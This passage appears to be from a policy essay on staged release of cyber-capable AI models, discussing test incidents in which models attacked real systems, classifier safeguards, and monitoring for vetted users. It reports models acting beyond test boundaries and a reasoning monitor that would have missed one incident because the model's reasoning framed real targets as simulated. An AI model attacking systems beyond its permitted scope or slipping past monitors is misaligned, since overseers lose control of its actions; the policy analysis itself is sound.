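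These incidents show that holding a model back has risks, but they are a weak argument for releasing it sooner. Developers must test a model before choosing its safeguards, so an earlier release would have meant less testing or rushed testing. Anthropic found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. The tests lacked safeguards and proper isolation from the internet, and a developer can add both without releasing the model.

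Earlier release could also do much more damage. Attackers used a DeepSeek model in 440 PaperCut break-ins. If each break-in cost $20,000, that campaign alone would have cost $8.8 million, and Anthropic's four test incidents would have to average $2.2 million each to match it. Nobody has published the actual losses in either case, and future test incidents could be far worse if more capable models escape.

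The incidents matter for defender-first release because vetted users may also run a model with some of its cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is asking the model to attack anything. But some vetted users test networks by attacking them. Before these users get access, they need an isolated test environment, a clear list of permitted targets and monitoring that can stop the model in time.

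Monitoring has to cover what the model does as well as how it explains its actions. Anthropic tried new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the systems it was attacking as simulated.
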